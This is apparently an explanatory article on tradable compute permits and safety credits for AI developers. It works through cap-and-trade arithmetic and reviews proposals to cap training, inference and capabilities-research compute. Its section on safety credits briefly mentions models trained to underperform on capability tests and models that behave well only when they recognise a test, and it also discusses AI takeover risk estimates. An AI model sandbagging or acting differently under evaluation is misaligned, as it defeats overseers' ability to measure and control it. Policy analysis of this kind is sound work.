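# Tradable compute permits and safety credits for AI developers, and the effect of non-signatories

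## How tradable obligations work

Tradable compute permits and safety credits are two proposed ways of regulating the companies that build artificial intelligence. Under a permit scheme, a public authority would limit the total computing power that AI developers may use, divide that total into permits, and let developers buy and sell them. Under a credit scheme, a developer that did more safety work than the authority required would earn credits and could sell them to a developer that had done less. As of October 2026, no government appears to run either. Both ideas come from environmental policy, where pricing pollution is now routine. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) counts 87 operating carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover nearly 30% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

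A permit, usually called an allowance in emissions law, is the right to use one unit of a capped quantity. For compute, the unit might be 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations chips perform. A cap-and-trade scheme fixes the total number of permits and lets holders trade them. A baseline-and-credit scheme instead sets each firm a baseline and lets firms that do better than it earn tradable credits, without fixing the total. In either scheme, a firm complies by holding at least as many permits or credits as its use or obligation requires.

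### Three developers under one cap

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, would use 100, 60 and 40 units of compute a year without a limit. An authority wants to cut the total from 200 to 140, so it gives each developer permits for 70% of its unrestricted use, which comes to 70, 42 and 28 units.

A developer that cuts its compute use drops its least useful work first, so each further cut costs more than the last. A firm's marginal compliance cost is the cost of cutting its compute use, or raising its safety work, by one more unit. In this example, each developer's marginal cost equals the number of units it has cut, so the tenth unit costs 10 and the thirtieth costs 30. The total cost of cutting q units is q²/2.

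| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use with no scheme | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Permits received | 70 | 42 | 28 | 140 |
| Cut without trade | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Cost without trade | 450 | 162 | 72 | 684 |
| Cut with trade | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Permits bought (+) or sold (−) | +10 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Cost of cuts with trade | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Cost after paying for permits | 400 | 160 | 40 | 600 |

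Without trade, A's last cut costs it 30, while C could make one more for about 12. If C makes that cut and sells the freed permit to A at a price between those two costs, both are better off. Such trades benefit both sides until all three developers have the same marginal cost, which happens at a price of 20. A then buys 10 permits, 2 from B and 8 from C.

The saving is 84, or about 12%, and every developer shares in it, though B gains only 2. Total compute is 140 with or without trade, because the cap sets it. Trade changes who cuts and what the cuts cost. The saving also depends on the initial allocation. If the authority had handed out permits for 80, 40 and 20 units, no developer would have had a reason to trade.

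### The least-cost argument

The Canadian economist John Dales proposed tradable pollution rights in 1968, in his book on water pollution, *Pollution, Property and Prices*. A government would decide how much waste a body of water may take, issue that many rights to discharge it, and let polluters trade them. Berta (2020) points out in *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of these early proposals, that Dales thought the right level of pollution was impossible to calculate. He left that choice to politics and thought economics could only help reach the chosen level cheaply. Dales also distinguished owning a thing from owning a right to use it. The same distinction applies to compute, because a permit would limit how much a developer may compute regardless of who owned the chips.

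Dales gave no formal proof that trading minimises cost, but Montgomery (1972) did in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. His teacher Kenneth Arrow had shown that markets could in principle deal with pollution if each pair of polluter and victim had its own market, but had run into the problem that a market with one buyer and one seller has no competition. Montgomery started from this problem and, as Berta explains, solved it by recognising that victims of many kinds of pollution do not care who emitted it, so a single market can serve many polluters.

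The argument needs a binding cap, meaning fewer permits than firms would otherwise use. With 200 permits in the example the price would be zero and nobody would cut anything. It also needs firms that are price-takers, each too small to move the permit price by its own buying or selling. Take one such firm. It would use u units with no scheme, holds a permits, and faces a price p. If it cuts q units, its bill is

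c(q) + p × (u − q − a),

where c(q) is the cost of cutting and the second term is what it pays for extra permits, or earns from spare ones when the term is negative. The firm makes this sum as small as it can by cutting until the marginal cost of the next unit equals p. Every firm sees the same p, so all of them stop at the same marginal cost. No cheaper division of the cuts then exists: moving one unit of cutting from one firm to another would save at most p and cost at least p. Full compliance, the remaining premise, makes total use match the number of permits. In the example each developer cuts p units, the three cuts must add up to 60, and p is therefore 20.

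The firm's allocation, a, affects its bill but not how far it cuts. If C received all 140 permits, it would sell 80 to A and 40 to B, each would still cut 20, and the total cost would still be 600. C would finish 2,200 ahead. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They think it explains much of the political appeal of cap-and-trade, because legislators can hand out permits to win votes without weakening the cap or raising its total cost. Their example is the American Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, when extra allowances for Ohio's coal-burning power stations won the support of the state's senator John Glenn.

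The independence property is fragile, though. If a developer C held every permit, it would be a monopolist and could withhold some to raise the price, which violates the price-taking assumption. Hahn and Stavins list five other conditions that can undermine the property: the cost of finding trading partners and negotiating, uncertainty, allocations that depend on a firm's later behaviour, firms that do not minimise costs, and regulators who treat firms differently. They reviewed eight existing trading systems and found support for independence in some. Berta adds that Dales and Montgomery both assumed the market would find its equilibrium price at no cost. The property also depends on full compliance, because a firm that cheats no longer matches its marginal cost to the price.

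Montgomery's theorem is also narrower than the version in common circulation. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate the problem he solved. Smoke from different chimneys does different amounts of harm at different places, so the task is to find the emissions e₁, e₂ and so on that

minimise Σ cᵢ(eᵢ), subject to Σ dᵢⱼeᵢ ≤ qⱼ* at every place j,

where dᵢⱼ is the pollution that one unit from source i adds at place j, and qⱼ* is the most that the authority will accept there. Montgomery showed that any initial allocation leads to the least-cost result when the permits count pollution where it lands. For permits that simply count emissions, under the trading rule he imposed, only some initial allocations work, and in some cases none does. The difficulty vanishes if a unit does the same harm wherever it comes from, because every dᵢⱼ is then equal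 and one cap on the sum is enough.

Under a plain compute permit, 10^25 operations count the same at a careful developer as at a careless one, whatever the difference in risk. The permit also doesn't limit concentration. In the example, trade raises A's share of all compute from 50% to 57%, while C, the smallest, ends up using half as much as before. Total compute is unchanged, but someone worried about power concentrating in one company would not consider the two outcomes equivalent. The authority could set a trading ratio that requires a buyer to give up, say, two units from one source for one unit from another, but it would have to know how the risks compare.

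### Fixed rules, taxes and baselines

A regulator could instead set a fixed rule for each firm. Ordering every developer to cut by 30% gives the figures in the no-trade column, at a cost of 684. Ordering cuts of 20 each would lower the cost to 600 without a market, but the regulator would need to know every developer's costs. Krupnick and colleagues concede in a footnote that an authority with that information could give each polluter the right number of permits. The case for trading rests on the authority not having it, and Baudry et al. (2020) list modest information requirements among the instrument's supposed advantages.

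A tax doesn't require that information either. If the authority charged 20 for every unit of compute, each developer would cut 20 units and pay tax on the rest, and the cuts would again cost 600. The developers would also pay 2,800 in tax, which partly explains why companies tend to prefer free permits. William Baumol and Wallace Oates published the proof for taxes in 1971, a year before Montgomery published his for permits, and the mathematics is nearly the same.

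A tax and a cap produce different results when the authority misjudges the cost of cutting. Suppose cutting is twice as expensive as it thought. Facing a tax of 20, each developer now cuts only 10 units, and total use is 170 instead of 140. Under the cap, use stays at 140, but the permit price doubles to 40 and the cuts cost 1,200. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. Baumol and Oates did not worry about this, since a government that missed its target could raise the tax and try again. Dales called this trial and error and thought it costly to administer. It has a further drawback for AI, at least where the worry is about what a model can do, because a model trained when the tax was too low still exists after the tax goes up.

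Baseline-and-credit gives the same result as cap-and-trade until a new developer enters. Baselines of 70, 42 and 28 units would reproduce the table exactly, with B earning 2 credits and C earning 8. Under the cap, a newcomer that would otherwise use 30 units and has the same cost of cutting as the others must buy permits out of the existing 140, and the price rises to 22.5. Under baseline-and-credit, it receives its own baseline of 21 units, on the same 70% rule, so permitted use grows to 161 and the price falls to 17.25. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a proposal for permits covering the compute that serves users. They note that a credit programme does not cap the total, which can keep rising in a growing industry. Safety credits would have to use baselines, because nobody wants to cap the total amount of safety work.

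Several other things in the AI industry have similar names, but none of them limits how much compute anyone may use or requires any safety work. Cloud credits are prepaid or donated time on a provider's computers, and a customer that runs out can pay for more. A tax credit for safety research lowers a developer's tax bill, but no other developer can use it to meet an obligation. Futures on compute prices let a buyer lock in a price now for computing time later.

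### Why compute is the unit

"Compute" has two meanings, and a permit scheme has to specify which one it uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes the hardware from the number of operations the hardware performs on a task. The usual unit for counting these is the floating-point operation (FLOP), while operations per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed.

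Developers use compute both for training, when a model learns from data, and for inference, when the finished model runs each time someone uses it. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a leading model takes close to 10^27 FLOP. They estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If each permit covered 10^25 FLOP, the training run would need about 100 permits and a year of queries about 70, so a scheme that covered only training or only inference would leave out a large part of the compute used.

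Law already uses compute thresholds, which pick out models trained with more than a stated amount of compute and attach duties to them, such as reporting to the government or testing for dangerous capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one, and President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act, which Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, provides for another. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A threshold of this kind creates nothing to trade and does not limit total compute, so a developer that performs the duties may train as many large models as it can afford.

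A permit scheme needs a more precise definition of training compute than a threshold does. A loose definition misplaces some models near a threshold, but under a permit scheme it would also give developers a reason to move work into operations that need no permits. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage, and omit test runs and later refinement. The EU Act counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of artificial training data. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if its fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

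A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Regulators might prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, since these are what they fear, but nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. In the article's example, smaller versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored, but a regulator still learns what a model can do only after someone has trained it.

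*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) also argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas a supplier can refuse to deliver chips. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Officials can measure and verify quantities of computation. A small number of companies dominate several steps of chip production, so governments have only a few places to watch.

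Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, which weakens the case for permits more than the case for thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. If that pace held, a developer could do with 70 permits what had taken 140 nine months earlier. To hold capabilities steady, an authority would have to halve the cap every nine months, and the permit price would presumably rise each time. Sastry and colleagues also warn of specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. The paper on thresholds concludes that compute should serve as a regularly updated filter that prompts a closer look. A permit scheme relies on compute much more heavily, because the law limits the number of operations itself and the market puts a price on it.

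### Developers outside the scheme

The example assumes that A, B and C all take part. A non-signatory is a developer or state that has not accepted the scheme's obligations, so it needs no permits and can ignore their price. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity worldwide that is subject to the obligations. Leakage is the increase in activity that the scheme causes outside its coverage, as a share of the reduction inside it. The least-cost result holds for any group of firms under the cap, even a small one, but it does not guarantee a limit on the world's total use of compute.

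Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them on their own machines, complicate this further. A signatory might hold a permit for every operation it used to train such a model, but inference happens on the hardware of whoever downloads it, and those users may hold no permits and may live in non-signatory countries.

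## Proposals to cap and trade AI compute

Two proposals from early 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI compute. In January, Bornstein and Bedi proposed permits for the compute that serves customers, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. In February, Joel Christoph proposed permits for the largest training runs, to give developers a financial reason to make their models safer. The World Economic Forum published his article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, and lists him as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School.

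Evidence of official support for either idea is thin. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of language models, claims that the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit echoed the idea of cap-and-trade for FLOP, but it cites no source. Elsewhere, it describes those commitments as pledges on evaluations and risk management. Its own example of compute governance is a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, not a tradable permit. The survey is therefore weak evidence that any company or government has endorsed compute trading.

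### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It caps the total compute those runs can use in a given period and auctions permits. The number of permits a developer needs for a given amount of compute depends on a multiplier, which is set by independent evaluations of the developer. Developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse get a lower multiplier.

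Christoph gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a permit covers 10^25 FLOP at a multiplier of 1 and costs $1 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs 100 permits. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs only 80 and saves $20 million. A careless one with a multiplier of 1.6 needs 160 and pays an extra $60 million. Developers have a reason to invest in safeguards as long as the safeguards cost less than the permits they save, so the incentive weakens as the permit price falls. If the regulator issued too many permits and the price fell to $100,000, the careful developer's safeguards would save it $2 million instead of $20 million.

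The multiplier acts as a trading ratio. If the careless developer sold its 160 permits to the careful one, they would cover 2 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27. The scheme therefore fixes total risk-weighted compute but allows raw compute to rise. With 1,000 permits in circulation, if all multipliers improved from 1 to 0.8, permitted compute would rise from 10^28 to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. This increase is justified only if a multiplier of 0.8 means 20% less risk per operation. An evaluator who reports that a model passed its tests is making a much weaker claim than that.

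*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) contains a formula that a regulator might adapt to decide how many permits a model needs, although it is meant for setting safety requirements on deployed models and involves no trading. It multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1. One measures autonomy, such as how freely the model can use tools and networks, and the other measures reach, the share of users and connected systems that the model could affect. A model with 10^27 FLOP of training compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4 would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both factors are relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models so far. In a permit market, if one company released a more autonomous model than any before it, the autonomy factor of every other model would fall, and other companies would need fewer permits for models that were as dangerous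 as before.

Timing is another difficulty, because developers need permits before they train a model, but evaluators can only test it once it exists. The regulator could base the multiplier on the developer's previous model and current safeguards, but this could misjudge the new model. Or it could calculate the permits owed after training, but then a developer whose model did badly in testing would have to buy more at short notice. Christoph does not say which he prefers.

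He would enforce the scheme through random audits and penalties that rise with repeated violations. These are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion without monitoring every run in real time, but he does not suggest an audit rate or the size of the fines. Revenue from the auctions could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and he wants permits to supplement evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He expects high-stakes runs to be hard to define, and he worries that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private companies. Developers might split their work into smaller runs to stay below the threshold. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because crossing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would raise the number of permits a run needs from zero to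 ten.

He is optimistic because the European Union's carbon market survived an early glut of permits and a price crash. Emissions under that scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%, though this before-and-after comparison includes reductions that would have happened without the market. It is also weak evidence about whether a regulator could weight permits by risk. Carbon regulators have not needed to do this, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

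### Permits for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi would exempt training because they think a cap on all AI compute would be unrealistic and would damage research. Only companies above a certain level of compute use would need permits, and only for inference that serves consumers. They estimate that OpenAI's queries use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. Answering them would take at least 120,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $3.6 billion, which smaller companies and universities cannot afford. Under the scheme, a small but efficient company could sell spare permits to a large, inefficient one.

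The authority would give the permits away, partly to discourage companies from moving abroad. Company i would receive

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the compute it uses, B is a benchmark for power per operation, and Cᵢ is an adjustment factor, which can simply be 1. The permits are in units of power. If the company itself uses Eᵢ of power per operation, its permits cover Fᵢ = Aᵢ/Eᵢ operations. With Cᵢ at 1, a company that exactly matches the benchmark can carry on as before, and one that needs half as much power per operation can either double its compute or sell half its permits.

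To predict the effect, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how much inference compute, x, to use in a year. More compute reduces the model's errors, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs a to run. Without permits, the company maximises

−x^(−k) − ax,

where the first term stands for errors and k determines how quickly they fall. The best choice is x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With permits, the company can sell any that it doesn't use at a price b. Using another unit of compute then costs it a in running costs and b in lost sales, so its best choice becomes

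x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, its use falls 29%, from 10 to 7.07. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that cap-and-trade provably reduces compute use.

### Where the permit price comes from

The proof takes the price b as given, but in a market every seller needs a buyer. Suppose all companies are identical and each holds permits for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 units and sell the other 2.93 permits, and nobody wants to buy. The price drops to zero, and every company goes on using 10 units. To find the price at which identical companies would neither want to buy nor to sell, set x* equal to F, the number of units that each company's permits cover. This gives

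b = k/F^(k+1) − a,

or zero if the result is negative. For k = 1 and a = 0.01:

| Units covered per company | Use at the assumed price of 0.01 | Market price | Use at the market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 7.07 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.0056 | 8 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.01 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 0.03 | 5 |

As under any cap, companies cut their use only if permits are scarce, and then by exactly the shortfall. In the last row, the assumed price is instead too low, because each company would use 7.07 units with permits for only 5. The number of permits doesn't appear in Bornstein and Bedi's formula for x*. They have in effect analysed a tax of b on each unit of compute, combined with a fixed payment to each company. Their result would hold if the authority promised to buy and sell unlimited permits at 0.01, but then the total would not be capped.

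Their claim that the scheme can leave companies better off depends on the same assumption. With permits for 10 units, a company's payoff in the model rises from −0.200 to −0.183, but only because it sells 2.93 permits that no company like it would buy. Real companies differ, so some would trade, and sellers with generous allocations might well gain. Total compute use would still fall only if permits were scarce overall.

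The allocation rule makes scarcity unlikely, because a company's permits increase with its own compute use. If two companies each use 100 units of compute and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of compute, each receives 100 permits. If the more efficient company needs 80 and the other needs 120, a sale of 20 permits lets both comply. If both then double their compute, the authority doubles their allocations once their measured output reflects the increase, and they comply again while using twice as much power. The rule works like an efficiency standard with tradable credits and, like other credit schemes, doesn't cap total use.

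It also weakens the incentive in their model. They give the EU's rolling two-year average as an example of how to measure output. Under a simple average of that kind, a company at the benchmark that runs one extra unit this year uses up one permit and receives half a permit more in each of the next two years. Apart from the delay, the extra unit needs no permits on balance, whereas in the formula for x* the company pays the full price b for it. The company still gains by using less power per operation. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, which would reduce total compute. But with Cᵢ at 1, permitted compute is Oᵢ × B/Eᵢ, so if B and Eᵢ fall at the same rate, the company is allowed to use as much compute as before.

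They also assume compliance, so a company in their model cannot exceed its permits. They call for harsh penalties in the text, but their equations include neither a penalty nor a chance of escaping detection.

A permit price on consumer inference alone could even increase the risk from dangerous models. A developer would need no permit to train a model or run it for internal research, and the chips that serve customers can often do this work too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Making it more expensive to serve customers would push some of that compute towards research.

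### A limit on capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies shift compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, preparing data, running experiments on algorithms, and any internal inference that supports this work. Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers ends up using 19% for capabilities research and 51% for customers.

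They estimate roughly that the 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. (The AI Futures Project has also discussed minimum shares for other uses in *How to pace the US frontier*. In the example that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research leave 5% for capabilities.)

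A model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows a rough comparison. Progress in it is proportional to the square root of research compute, and total compute doubles every six months. Getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field takes 18 months if companies spend half their compute on capability research. If they spend a share x instead, the time in months, T, satisfies

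2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At a share of 25%, this gives 22.1 months. At 15%, it gives 25.4 months, a delay of about seven months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the period in the model need not match Larsen and Dean's intelligence explosion, but the calculation shows why a large cut in research compute might cause only a modest delay. A cap on the share also allows more research compute as companies acquire chips. At Gan's rate of growth, 15% of a company's compute a year from now equals 60% of what it has today, close to the 64% that Larsen and Dean's example company starts with.

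Larsen and Dean's limit involves no trading. To make it tradable, an authority would have to convert each company's share into a quantity, such as hours on a standard chip. One clear benefit is that the authority could then fix the total, so a company that bought more chips would gain no right to do more research. Trading percentage points instead would loosen the limit. Suppose three companies have 100, 60 and 40 units of compute. A 15% limit allows them 15, 9 and 6 units of capabilities research, or 30 in all. If the smallest sold its 15 points to the largest, the largest could do 30 units of research by itself, and the total would rise to 39.

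With fixed quantities, total research compute stays at 30 units, and trade moves it to whichever company will pay the most. Economists usually see this as the advantage of trading, but it could defeat the purpose of a limit on AI progress. If the largest company bought all 30 units, it would have twice as much research compute as it would under the limit without trading. On Gan's square-root assumption, it would advance about 41% faster, so the most advanced model would arrive sooner.

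The most likely buyers of permits are the companies with the most to gain from being first. In Gan's model of the race, three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research shares, much stricter than 15%, would lengthen it to 69 months. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference in Gan's main case. A common limit removes that competition because no company can get ahead of the others, but tradable permits would let a company buy a lead. Gan does not model trading, which might also have a compensating benefit, because companies that sold their permits would stop developing stronger models, leaving fewer places where an accident could start.

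Trading would also make mislabelling more profitable. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot draw a clear line between capabilities research and other work. A company well below a limit it cannot trade has nothing to gain by relabelling its research. If it could sell spare permits, it would profit from every hour of capabilities work it passed off as safety research.

Permits for building hardware would avoid that problem. They are part of Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and other co-authors, which is one of the durable regimes that Larsen and Dean recommend. In the passage quoted by *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries agree to cap their total production of robots and compute and sell permits "to the highest bidder", and companies can then trade them freely. The state would distribute the revenue to citizens. Inspectors would only have to count machines,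 and companies would find it harder to avoid paying than under a tax because they would have to buy the permits before building anything. However, a permit to build a chip doesn't restrict what the chip's owner does with it, so Plan A's market would limit capabilities research only indirectly.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed cap loosens. If developers need g times fewer operations each year to get the same result, then C operations in t years will do the work of C × g^t operations today. At an improvement of 3x a year, 10^27 FLOP in two years will do the work of 9 × 10^27 FLOP today.

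The estimate mentioned earlier, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, amounts to about 2.5x a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5x. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to find out how training compute relates to the length of task that a model can complete. It then combines this relationship with a theoretical model to estimate the contribution of better algorithms. The difference between 2.5x and 3.5x matters a good deal to a regulator:

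| Improvement per year | What 10^27 FLOP can do after two years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed in two years to offset the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5x | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3x | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3.5x | 1.2 × 10^28 | 8.2 × 10^25 |

If training efficiency rises 2.5x to 3.5x a year, an authority that started with 100 permits of 10^25 FLOP would have to withdraw between 84 and 92 of them within two years to keep total effective compute constant. If it planned for 2.5x and the true rate was 3.5x, effective compute after two years would be nearly twice what it intended. Christoph's threshold for high-stakes runs would have to fall at the same rate. Otherwise, at 3x a year, a developer with no permits could stay just under 10^26 FLOP and after two years train a model that would have taken nearly 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

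Greater efficiency could lower or raise the permit price. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a ninefold improvement in efficiency would cut a company's unrestricted use from 10 units to 3.3. A cap of 7.07 would no longer bind, and the price would fall to zero, although those 3.3 units would accomplish as much as 30 did before. Real companies, however, have tended to respond to greater efficiency by doing more. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while total AI emissions kept rising because people used AI more. If demand for compute grows like that, a fixed cap could stay binding and the price could rise, even as developers can reach greater capabilities under it.

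A permit price would probably speed up the improvement too, since companies would save money by using fewer operations. Bornstein and Bedi want this effect. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. They argue that it responded by finding ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency gains would be a problem for Christoph's scheme, because a developer could reach a dangerous capability with fewer permits.

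Limiting research compute addresses this more directly than limiting training runs, because developers need compute to test new algorithms. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on the compute a company uses for internal research and development, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the first two. Larsen and Dean's 15% limit also covers experiments on algorithms. Algorithms would still improve under either proposal, because companies would keep their most promising experiments and could adopt ideas that outsiders publish. An authority would therefore still have to tighten its limit over time, though perhaps more slowly than the table suggests.

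## Whether safety work can be turned into a tradable credit

A market in safety credits would need a unit of safety work to trade, and no published proposal appears to define one in detail. Christoph's multiplier lowers the permit bill for safer developers, but it gives them no safety work to sell. The closest proposals are two rules that the AI Futures Project put forward in August 2026, a minimum amount of safety research and a ceiling on risk. An authority might adapt these rules, though neither involves trading.

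### The safety-compute minimum and the risk ceiling

Under the proposed minimum, each leading AI company would have to spend 25% of its compute on safety research and publish the results, or donate the compute to outside nonprofits. The AI Futures Project includes the publication requirement because it doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research. Most projects will probably mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. If a company used this compute for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly check that the work was public. They could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture.

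The minimum would start at about 5% and rise once the rule was working. At 5%, it wouldn't matter much if companies spent all of it on capabilities. However, companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their most advanced models.

The risk ceiling would rely on independent assessors with the same access as employees. They would estimate the chance that a company's operations over some future period cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently taking power from humanity. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. The example behind this figure has three companies and the same 18-month dangerous period as Gan's model of the race. The chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under the ceiling. The arithmetic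 roughly works, since three companies that each incur 1% a month for 18 months would together incur

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%.

(The American aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.)

However, a monthly ceiling does not cap the total risk. If caution stretched the 18-month period to 30 months and each company still ran a 1% risk every month, the total would be 60%. Adding a fourth company would raise the total over 18 months to 52%. To cap the total, an authority would have to issue permits for a limited amount of risk, which companies could use or sell, as in a cap-and-trade system.

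### The argument for trading safety work

As with compute permits, developers A and B could both gain if A finds safety work expensive and pays B to do some of it more cheaply. Everyone else is no worse off as long as three premises hold:

1. A unit of safety work at B does as much good as a unit at A.
2. An authority can measure the units.
3. B would not have done the work without the payment.

All three depend on what the unit is. There are at least four candidates:

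| Unit | What earns a credit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety compute | Chip-hours spent on safety research | Rewards effort that achieves nothing |
| Published results | Papers, tools and data that others can use | Has no common measure of value |
| Evaluation scores | Better results on safety tests | Rewards training to the test |
| Estimated risk | A lower estimate from assessors | Depends on judgement |

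Compute is the easiest to measure, because auditors can check which jobs ran on which chips. But a developer that earned a credit for every chip-hour would gain as much from a wasteful experiment as from a clever one. Each additional chip-hour may also achieve less than the last. In Gan's model of the race between AI companies, half of a company's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute it uses for safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only 62%. When Gan imposes a 25% share on three racing companies, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The companies respond by raising capabilities research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which is all they have left, and without that response the probability would fall further. They can go that far because companies in the model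 gain nothing from customers' use of their AI, so the real response would probably be smaller.

Safety compute can also advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would speed up capabilities as much as using another 5% for capabilities research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work at all. A developer that specialised in selling credits would therefore advance capabilities more through its safety work than one that only met the minimum.

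Published results are closer to what a buyer of safety research wants, but they are hard to count. If every paper earned one credit, developers would split each finding into several papers. If a panel scored the papers, credits would depend on the panel's guesses about which findings will matter.

Evaluation scores are conveniently numerical, but adding up improvements across models makes little sense, because a ten-point gain may remove a serious danger from one model and a trivial one from another. Developers can also game tests. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train models to do badly on capability tests to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by using AI to review the companies' research. With safety tests, developers would be tempted to train a model to behave well only when it recognises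 a test.

Estimated risk is the most attractive unit in principle, because one percentage point of global catastrophe risk is equally bad whichever company causes it, but it is also the hardest to measure. Assessors would probably rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that reviewing them is subjective, so inadequate ones might sometimes pass, and that reviewers would have more room to do companies favours. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors and concedes that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

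Trading would make errors in these estimates more harmful. Suppose A and B each pose a true risk of 1%, but assessors estimate A's risk at 0.5% and B's at 1.5%, and the ceiling for each company is 1%. Without trading, B has to cut its risk by a third, which lowers the true total from 2% to about 1.67%. The mistake about A does no harm because A has no use for its spare allowance. With trading, A sells its spare half a percentage point to B, so both companies comply on paper without changing anything, and the true total stays at 2%.

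### When a unit does more good at one developer than another

Suppose a unit of safety work removes 4 units of risk at developer A and 1 at developer B. The work costs $10 million at A and $2 million at B. If A pays B to do one unit in its place, they save $8 million between them, but total risk rises by 3 units, because A's models lose 4 units of protection and B's gain 1.

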